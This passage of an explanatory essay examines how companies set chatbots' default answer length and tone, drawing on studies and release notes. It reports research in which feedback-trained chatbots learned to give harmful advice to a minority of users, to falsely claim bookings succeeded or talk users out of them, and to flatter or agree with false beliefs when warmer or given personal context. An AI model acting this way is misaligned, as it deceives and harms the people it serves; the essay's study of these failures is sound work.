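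Even such a small group can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose ordinary users give good advice a reward of 1 and bad advice 0, while the 2% do the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets an average reward of 0.98, while one that gives bad advice only to the 2% gets 1. An A/B test would record this as a slight improvement in satisfaction. But for those users, the reward rises from 0 to 1 when the advice is bad, so training pushes the chatbot towards giving them harmful answers as strongly as if everyone were like them.

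A chatbot has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. In a live product, the user who wrote the prompt judges the answer, and the chatbot may have months of that user's conversations stored in memory.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm, with limited success. Mixing in conventional safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking service the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to another form of deception, talking users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

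Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained chatbot's scores were no worse than the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations.

OpenAI decided to add sycophancy evaluations. A general test would probably have caught the April flattery, which was easy to see, but it could miss a model that gives bad advice to only a few people. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to prompts like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

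The study shows that this kind of targeting can arise from ordinary training on feedback. It doesn't show how common the targeting is, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. They acknowledge that the setting in which users enjoyed harmful choices was unrealistic. I see the result as a reason to test for targeting, not as evidence that any company's chatbot does it.

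### How companies have used these signals since

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The company says GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*).

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to use feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They also report that the earlier shift towards such signals had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.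 The memo shows what OpenAI wanted, but not how much weight user feedback has had in its later models.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious approach. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These models agreed closely with the ordinary reward model about which chatbots were better, but the developers judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery were common, so the models rewarded flattery.

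After a failed experiment, the developers used these predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers to choose training examples. This limits the damage, though many rounds could still move the chatbot in the same direction.

Removing a bad reward may not remove the habits it created. OpenAI's disclosure about a different reward, one unrelated to user ratings, illustrates this. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a reward for ChatGPT's optional "nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

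Mentions of goblins also spread to answers outside the nerdy personality. OpenAI says this can happen when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data. Flattery learned from users' clicks could spread the same way and continue after developers remove the reward that caused it.

### Whether user signals favour length

The thumbs-up predictor in *CharacterFlywheel* favoured verbose answers, but not necessarily because users like to read more. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model learned to score verbose answers above clarifying questions. A chatbot trained on that reward would guess what the user meant and cover several possibilities, even when asking a short question might have let it give a short answer.

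Training on Meta's hearts, however, hardly changed the length of the chatbots' answers. The heart model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with length, but Han and colleagues had made sure the correlation was low before they trained the chatbots. The result shows that developers can use this kind of feedback without making answers longer, but it doesn't show that users' reactions are unrelated to length in general.

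Evidence about answer length is more limited for GPT-4o. Engadget described the April version as "verbose in its praise", but OpenAI did not mention length in either of its accounts. Rewarding return visits or continued conversation could make answers longer or shorter, since a user might come back for thorough answers, or keep talking because a short answer left something out.

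## Setting the default length of answers

Users' reactions are a poor guide to how long an answer should be, so the company has to choose a default length for when users don't ask for a particular one. This choice affects many people, since a billion use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

### What a longer answer costs

If a company charges $20 per million tokens its model writes, a 600-token answer costs 1.2 cents. Making the answer 30% shorter saves 0.36 cents, or $3.6 million over a billion answers. ChatGPT would write a billion answers in a week if each user received only one. If each user received ten a week, the saving would be about $1.9 billion a year.

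List prices vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)* gives $30 per million output tokens for that model, against a median of $10 for models of its class. The saving over a billion answers would be $5.4 million at the higher price and $1.8 million at the median.

The provider may save much less than $3.6 million, because the list price customers pay also has to cover a profit margin and the company's other expenses. The provider's own cost per token depends on the hardware and on how many requests it can process together. Shortening the visible answer also doesn't shorten any hidden reasoning that came before it.

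Who benefits from shorter answers depends on how customers pay. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long the answers are, so the provider bears the cost of extra tokens and has a reason to keep answers short. A developer who pays by the token bears that cost instead, and the provider earns more from longer answers, at least until the developer switches to a cheaper model. Subscribers also benefit from shorter answers if their usage limits depend on tokens, because they reach those limits later.

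Shorter answers save readers time. An answer of 600 tokens is about 450 English words, which take nearly two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The 30% cut saves about 34 seconds for a reader who would have read the whole answer. If that reader's time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved is worth 19 cents, or roughly 50 times the saving in computing. Many people skim, so the real figure is lower, but readers' time is still a much stronger reason for brevity than the computing bill.

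Shortening an answer can also remove something the reader needed. If the reader notices, they ask a follow-up question. If the second answer is 420 tokens long, the provider's saving disappears once about 43% of users have to ask again. It is worse if the reader doesn't notice, because they may act on incomplete advice and still rate the answer highly. Putting the most important information first can reduce this risk without making the answer longer, and it lets readers stop early. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made the model do this more reliably.

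Chatbots display text as they write it, usually faster than anyone can read, so most of the wait comes before the first word. Shortening answers therefore reduces delay less than one might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* notes that users notice this initial wait and advises developers to have the model open longer tasks with a brief update. The update adds a few words but can make the product feel faster.

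Companies can shorten the wait for an answer by reducing the hidden reasoning. OpenAI lowered ChatGPT's standard thinking time in January 2026 because it had seen users prefer faster responses, and lowered it slightly again in February. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March, after long reasoning had made the program appear frozen for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reversed the change in April because users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks. The best compromise between speed and quality seems to depend on what people use the product for.

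A shorter default may lower a chatbot's ratings, since raters and reward models have often favoured longer answers. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* reports that a chatbot told to be concise can seem less expert. A company that judges a shorter default only by users' immediate reactions could therefore reject a change that would have served users better.

### How companies and users control length

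Training has the widest effect. A developer can choose shorter examples for supervised fine-tuning or correct the reward for length, and the model then tends to write shorter answers everywhere. But training is slow and can change other behaviour. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended this version to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected more flagged content. OpenAI didn't explain the connection.

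A system prompt is much quicker to change, and just as quick to withdraw, but a single sentence has to suit every conversation in the product. A length limit that works for a question about opening hours may be far too low for a comparison of mortgages. Such instructions therefore usually include an exception for tasks that need more detail, and the model has to identify those tasks.

Since GPT-5, developers who build on OpenAI's models have had a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. It affects how much the model writes in its final answer, while another setting controls how much it reasons first, so a developer can ask for a short answer to a problem that needs a lot of thought. A cap on output tokens is much cruder, because the model stops when it reaches the cap, even in the middle of a sentence, rather than planning a shorter answer.

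Users can ask for a length in their message or save a standing preference. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on these custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on paid and education plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In August it added a slider for Plus and Pro users that it says controls how much thought ChatGPT puts into each response, though more thought does not necessarily mean a longer reply.

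Most people keep the default even when they can change it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, it showed notices at startup and provided a selector in the program so that users could raise it again. Anthropic reports that most of them kept the default. Users of a programming tool are probably more willing than most people to change a setting.

### What companies say they are aiming for

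OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers. OpenAI wants its models to be thorough and informative, to take on laborious tasks without complaint, and to give people something they can use immediately, such as a complete email or code that runs. It also wants them to avoid uninformative or repetitive text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers who pay by the token, and to avoid leaving an answer unfinished because it reached the limit on a single message.

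Developers and users can override these defaults. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive by five levels of authority, with guidelines at the lowest level, below user requests. A user who asks for a 3,000-word answer to a simple question should therefore get one.

Anthropic has published similar guidance in the system prompts for its Claude app. Versions from 2025 called for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex, open-ended ones. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol answers simple questions directly and gives fuller answers for planning, research and writing.

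Neither company sets a word count in this guidance, and choosing one would be difficult because it is hard to recognise what a question needs. The answer to "Can I take these two medicines together?" might be one word, but leaving out a warning about dosage could do harm. The guidance also gives raters no way to decide when an answer is too long, so they still have to use their own taste.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and the 30% figure

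OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the company promises answers that are "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance", with less verbosity and formatting and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. It reports that the new model used 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines.

Those percentages describe the answers to one prompt, "how do i tell my coworker to quit yapping all the time". They appear in a caption below the two answers, and OpenAI gives no average over a larger set.

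The GPT-5.3 answer is about 250 words. It lists five numbered approaches, each with a sentence to say to the coworker, and most have a comment on why it works. It ends with three things to avoid and an offer to tailor the advice. The GPT-5.5 answer also suggests five sentences, but gives each only a short label. It then adds three tips and a remark that chronic talkers usually mean no harm. At the same reading speed as before, the GPT-5.5 answer takes about 20 seconds less to read.

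The new answer loses some substance, as it omits the warnings against apologising too much and relying on hints, although it adds a sentence for meetings and the advice to interrupt sooner. OpenAI acknowledges in the caption that the older answer was more complete, especially on what not to do, but considers it overbuilt for a casual question. That judgement is reasonable for this question, but the company may well have chosen the example because it shows the change clearly.

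Another pair of answers in the same announcement, to a question about new tea shops in San Francisco, shows a smaller difference. The GPT-5.3 answer has about 230 words and the GPT-5.5 answer about 205, a cut of roughly a tenth. The GPT-5.5 answer also draws on the user's past chats, so this isn't a clean test of length, but it does show that the cut isn't always 30%.

Press coverage made the figure sound broader. In Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant*, the reviewer cites OpenAI for a reduction of about 30% "in certain scenarios" and says their own tests matched it. A reviewer's impression on launch day is weak evidence about the average, but it suggests the change was noticeable.

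OpenAI went on adjusting length and layout for months. Its release notes describe these changes to ordinary text answers:

| Date (2026) | Model | Change in length or layout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are overly long or heavy with bullet points |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less templated formatting; answers more likely to cover every requirement and explain a recommendation |
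| 6 July | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Fewer repetitive or overly structured answers |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers |
| 7 October | GPT-6 | A choice between plain text and a mixture of text, visuals and interactive elements |

The May entry came only three weeks after the launch, so the first reduction evidently hadn't gone far enough. The June update may have made answers longer, since covering every requirement and explaining a recommendation usually takes more words. OpenAI published no average lengths with any of these entries, so it's impossible to say whether the default became shorter over the year, or by how much.

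GPT-6 also makes length harder to define. If a user asks how to split a bill and ChatGPT responds with a small calculator, the answer may have very few words but still give the user plenty to look at. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking, then add further findings. The user can start reading sooner but can't tell at the start how long the answer will be.

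In its entries up to 30 November, OpenAI announced no further change to the length of text answers, which had been too long. It said that month that it was still working on the depth and detail of answers in voice conversations, where listeners can't skim. Those answers may have been too short.

### Anthropic's limit of 25 and 100 words

Anthropic's attempt to shorten answers is more informative than OpenAI's because Anthropic later measured the effect of a particular instruction. It made the attempt in Claude Code, which works through a programming task in many steps. Between steps, Claude Code calls tools, for example to read a file or run a test, and it often writes some text before each call. When it finishes, it writes a final response to the user.

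In April 2026 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be verbose. Anthropic says this made the model smarter on hard problems but also made it produce more tokens. The company reduced the verbosity through training, prompting and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. One new instruction in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

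Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality on the evaluations it had chosen, and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It also applied to two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, before this instruction existed, because of other changes. While investigating those complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time to see what each contributed, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

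The first tests missed the effect mainly because they covered too little. Anthropic mentions a drop on only one evaluation even in the broader set, so a narrower set could easily have left out the kind of task where performance dropped. The company also says the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing a whole prompt shows only the total result, so a gain from one line can hide a loss from another. Removing the lines one by one avoids this problem.

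Chance also makes a drop of this size hard to detect. If a model solves 70% of 500 programming tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 points would look like ordinary variation. Each run would need about 1,900 tasks for 3 points to equal two standard errors. Anthropic hasn't named the evaluation or said how many tasks it contained, so chance may or may not have hidden the drop.

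Anthropic also traced users' complaints to two earlier faults, which it had fixed before it added the word limits. One was the lower default for reasoning effort, which lasted from 4 March to 7 April. The other was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions from 26 March to 10 April. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, and Anthropic says the result looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration.

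Anthropic doesn't explain how the word limits made the code worse. One plausible reason is that the text between tool calls also serves as the model's notes. A model that writes down why a test failed can use that explanation at the next step, and 25 words may be too few for it. The bug offers some support for this idea, since the model became forgetful and repetitive when it lost its earlier reasoning. The 100-word limit on final responses seems less likely to have mattered, because the code is already written by then. But Anthropic reports one result for the whole instruction, so outsiders can't tell which limit reduced the quality.

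The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. In this case users' feedback favoured quality. Programmers find out quickly whether their code runs, while people asking for advice about a coworker usually can't tell so quickly whether the advice is good.

### When brevity raises errors

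A 3% drop on one programming evaluation doesn't show how short answers affect accuracy in general. Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on whether the extra text in a longer answer helps the model get the answer right.

Questions that contain a mistake often need longer answers. In 2025 Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reported in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that instructions to be concise made most of the models it tested less factually reliable. In the worst cases, their resistance to hallucination fell by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that a good rebuttal takes space. If someone asks for a brief account of why an event happened, and it never did, a model can meet the length limit by accepting the premise, but it needs more room to reject the premise and explain why. A length limit can therefore produce the same result as sycophancy, even if the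 model has no tendency to please.

Short default answers also suit open-ended factual questions poorly, at least when the brevity comes from training, as Lamparth and colleagues found with their length penalty. A model can shorten an answer by leaving out qualifications, which makes doubtful claims sound certain.

Shortening answers also makes calculation less reliable when the model does its working in the answer. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, a user showed the chatbot a solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asked whether it looked okay. The model first said it was correct. A few lines later it substituted the user's answer, x = 3, into the equation, found that √10 doesn't equal 2, traced the error to an earlier step and arrived at the right solution, (3 + √33)/2. If the answer had ended after its first sentence, it would have told the user that a wrong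 solution was correct.

GPT-5.3 Instant also found that x = 3 failed, but it wrongly answered that the equation had no real solution. Writing more gives a model a chance to find its mistake but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model that checks its work in hidden reasoning could give a short, correct reply from the start. This is a good argument for controlling the length of the reasoning separately from the length of the reply, although Claude Code's models could reason before answering and still did worse under the limit.

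### When shorter answers are as good or better

In ordinary dialogue, developers can shorten answers considerably without an obvious loss. Zhao and colleagues' correction, called bias fitting, cut length by about 30% while the chatbots' test results improved slightly. Those tests didn't measure factual accuracy, but the results suggest that much of the removed text was padding.

When an answer consists of separate facts, shortening it might reduce errors simply because there are fewer claims to get wrong. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims then has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 14 claims has a 25% chance. Whether the reader is better off with the shorter answer depends on which six claims were dropped. Omitting side effects from advice about a medicine could do far more harm than omitting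 trivia from a biography.

The same arithmetic applies when companies report progress by counting errors, because the count can fall when a model becomes more accurate or when it simply makes fewer claims. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. If the new answers contained 30% fewer claims, both true and false, the number of false ones would fall by 30% with no improvement in accuracy. The error rate per claim would then need to fall by only about a third to reach the full 52.5% reduction. OpenAI doesn't report how length changed on those prompts, so this is only an illustration.

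Research on hidden reasoning also links shorter text to better results. In *Don't Overthink It* (2025), Michael Hassid and colleagues had models reason about the same question several times, and found that the shorter chains of reasoning were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. A word limit might not have improved the long ones, though, because a model may write more when it is struggling. To test the effect of brevity itself, researchers have to impose it, as Giskard did with its instructions and Anthropic did when it compared prompts with and without the limit.

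A company that wants shorter default answers can most safely cut repeated points, decorative formatting and offers of further help, since a correct answer rarely depends on them. A fixed word limit is riskier because it can also cut warnings, corrections of the user's premise and the steps of a calculation.

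## Setting the default tone of answers

A company also has to choose how warm, formal or playful its chatbot sounds to people who haven't asked for a particular tone. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default tone several times since it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and users have complained both of too much warmth and of too little.

### ChatGPT's changing manner

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the newly released GPT-5, which was less effusive. Many users protested the loss of GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Others said GPT-5 felt too cold, so OpenAI made it warmer, as Tech Digest reports. The company described the additions as small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

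OpenAI then gave users more control by introducing a set of base styles with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In December, it added separate settings for traits such as warmth and enthusiasm, each with the options "More", "Less" and "Default", according to iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025).

Users also complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sounded like a therapist by default, reassuring people who had only asked a practical question. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of OpenAI's goals for GPT-5.3 Instant, launched in March 2026, was to make ChatGPT feel less "cringe". Telling a calm person to take a breath assumes a feeling they haven't expressed but, unlike April's flattery, doesn't endorse a false belief.

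In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model, with shorter answers and fewer emojis. OpenAI promised a "warmer, more natural tone" (ForkLog, 2026). Three weeks later it adjusted the model to sound more natural in everyday conversation, and in June it released a version that it called "much more fun to talk to". According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said this version was also better at recognising the intent behind a question and adapting its response.

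GPT-6 reached ordinary chats on 7 October. OpenAI presented it as a change in the form of answers, with visuals and interactive elements, and announced no new tone for written replies. Its entries for the rest of the month include new voices and accents for spoken conversations, but no change to the tone of text.

Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite their objections. With GPT-5.1, the company had promised clear notice before retiring models and time to evaluate new ones, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. When GPT-5.5 Instant arrived, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), but free users could not.

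These complaints don't show how many people disliked each version, since users who have just lost a favourite chatbot have more reason to post than contented users. But they do suggest why OpenAI kept making changes. Suppose half of users want a warmth of 3 on a ten-point scale and the other half want 8. A default of 3 or 8 suits one group and leaves the other 5 points from what they want, while a default of 5.5 leaves everyone 2.5 points away. No fixed setting satisfies both groups, so each change gives a different group reason to complain.

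The same person may also want sympathy after a bad day at work and just a spreadsheet formula an hour later. A model that can tell which is wanted can do better than any fixed tone, but it can also misjudge, as GPT-5.2 Instant did when it reassured users who didn't want reassurance.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

A warmer default may also affect what the chatbot tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by making five models warmer and comparing each with its original version. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

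The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to make each answer warmer while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the five models on the rewritten answers with SFT. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

Each model then answered questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets:

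| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (MASK Disinformation) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, or about seven more wrong answers per hundred. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

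To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. About 7 of those points reflect a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models were already that much worse when the user stated no belief. The false belief added roughly another 4, so warmth training also increased sycophancy.

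### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks. They first gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge, school mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' results. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen almost no change.

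Length was another possible cause, because the warm models wrote shorter answers (an average of 734 characters instead of 877) and longer answers tended to contain fewer errors. But the association was small, at 0.32 points per 100 characters, or about half a point over the 143-character difference. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found an increase of 7.0 points.

The most informative check was to train models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three of these models performed about as well as their originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Training on this data therefore didn't harm accuracy by itself. The cold and warm answers may have differed in other ways too, but the harm appeared only with the warm ones.

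The researchers also asked for warmth in a system prompt, without retraining the models. The effect was smaller and less consistent, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated false beliefs.

I think this is good evidence that a common way of making a model warmer can make it less accurate. It is weaker evidence about warmth itself, because the researchers' warm style included validating language as well as empathy, inclusive pronouns and informal language. A model trained to validate people more often might easily start validating their mistakes too. The experiment can't show how much of the loss of accuracy would remain if the training answers had been affectionate and informal without being validating.

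The training method also differs from what large companies do. Ibrahim and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while a company can reward accuracy and a pleasant manner together. They acknowledge that more sophisticated training might avoid the problem, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. But small companies that build companion chatbots often use simple fine-tuning, and their users may disclose feelings more often than most.

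### Whether warmth and candour can be separated

Some of the sample answers on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's personalities are both warm and candid. In one example, a user writes that someone read their message an hour ago, and asks whether they are overthinking it. The "Friendly" answer begins "Probably. But that’s not a moral failing". The "Efficient" answer also challenges the user's worry, but less warmly: "You are assuming intent from silence."

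It is harder to say whether training can make a model warm without also making it agree with users when it shouldn't. A model may learn the two together, even if a careful writer would keep them separate.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports OpenAI's claim that it made GPT-5.5 Instant more direct "while keeping the warmth and personality" of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, the model also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

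This shows that a new version can be more accurate than the last without being deliberately made colder. But OpenAI changed many things at once, so the warmer tone may still have added errors. If better training removed ten errors and a warmer tone added three, OpenAI would still report seven fewer. To isolate the effect of tone, it would have to train two versions that differed only in warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

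A test set made up of flagged conversations may contain few of the cases in which a warm model would do worst. People flag an answer when they notice an error, and someone who holds a false belief is unlikely to flag an answer that confirms it.

In December 2025, Anthropic said that its tests of the Claude 4.5 models reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. This is evidence against assuming that tone can be changed without affecting the substance of answers, though one company's results don't prove that every training method involves a trade-off.

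Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways to weaken the link. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or they could train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, since ordinary conversation may contain too few such examples. The researchers haven't tested either proposal.

### What the chatbot knows about the user

Companies also adapt answers to the individual, which might seem to avoid the problem of a single default. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI made ChatGPT draw more actively on past chats, saved files and connected Gmail accounts. Paying users got these changes first. According to OpenAI, the changes became available on the free and low-cost plans from 9 June 2026, with ChatGPT drawing on fewer past chats for free users.

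Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such context affects agreement. They used invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a conversation history, and wrote messages in which these people made claims that needed correction or qualification. They then gave fourteen models from five companies the same messages with different accompanying material.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
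|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.5 points |
| Matching profile, then long technical material | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation that included personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Long technical material, no profile | −1.5 points |

The long material ran to 32,000 tokens, and the technical version consisted of questions and answers on mathematics, science and coding. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from personal information that fitted the user rather than from the mere presence of a profile. The effect was strongest when that information came directly before the message, and weaker when thousands of tokens separated them.

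Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in about 14% of cases when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34% when the user did not. The average across the test's three levels of openness was about 22%, so a rise of 7 points is an increase of roughly a third.

Agreement rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Personal context therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot much more sycophantic, though the study can't show why some models changed so little.

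The people were synthetic, and the researchers wrote each message to tempt a model into agreeing with that particular person. Real profiles are often sparse, out of date or irrelevant to the question. The 7 points measure how sensitive the models are under conditions that favour sycophancy, not how often it happens in a product.

### Memory built from real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people's chats. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

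The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The forum's users had judged the writer to be at fault in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

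| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini sided completely with the user in 30% of answers without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The students' conflicts weren't in their profiles, so the profiles gave no reason to think the students had behaved better than the Reddit writers.

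These increases are much larger than the 7 points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, and the instructions that Jain and colleagues gave the models may explain part of the difference. Along with the memory profile, they included a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer. They suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user, which would explain why a short profile had a far larger effect on Gemini and Claude than the complete chats. They also limited answers to 75 words, which left little room to sympathise with the user and then object.

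A chatbot can be too agreeable even if it agrees equally with everyone. GPT-5.1's agreement didn't change significantly with either kind of context, but it started at 41%, higher than Gemini's or Claude's.

The two studies found different effects from neutral context. Jain and colleagues also tested long conversations unrelated to the student, and found increases of 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease. This may be because Jain's unrelated conversations were ordinary exchanges with ChatGPT about facts and writing, while Bhattacharjee's were strictly technical. A model given pages of obliging chat may continue in that manner. The figure for Llama is less reliable because the model produced gibberish after more than half of the unrelated conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases.

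The students' chats affected political answers differently. Two of the models explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the chats made no significant difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's views, its explanations moved towards them, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model needs information about someone's politics to adapt a political explanation to them, but not to tell them that they did nothing wrong.

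A profile can still be useful, since a vegetarian who asks for a recipe doesn't want to repeat the fact each time. Problems arise when information that should shape a suggestion also shapes a judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the answer with one written without any context, which would show when the profile had changed the judgment but requires generating a second answer.

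The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* describes "memory sources", an OpenAI feature that shows some of the saved memories or past chats behind an answer and lets the user correct or delete them. This helps users who notice an outdated fact more than those who are pleased with an answer and have no reason to wonder whether a stranger would have received a different one.

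### Letting users choose

Letting users choose a tone avoids most of the compromise that a single default requires, since people who want a warmth of 3 and people who want 8 can each get what they want. By June 2026 OpenAI offered six personalities besides the default (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical). An earlier list in *Apply personality to all your chats* also included Nerdy, whose training reward had caused mentions of goblins to spread through ChatGPT's answers. The chosen style applies to every conversation, but not to things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as code or a résumé.

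OpenAI says that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. The help page supports this with sample answers but no measurements of accuracy, and the samples suggest that style and substance aren't always separate. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default personality begins "Technically… maybe", while Candid begins "Short answer: not really". Both answers are defensible and the stakes are low, but the same shift in emphasis could matter a good deal if the question were whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine.

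The separate warmth setting may also make answers less accurate. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the new controls probably work as an extension of custom instructions. If so, the closest published comparison is Ibrahim's system-prompt test, in which accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did after retraining. OpenAI's models may lose less accuracy than the three in that test, and the company could easily check by asking them the same questions under every setting.

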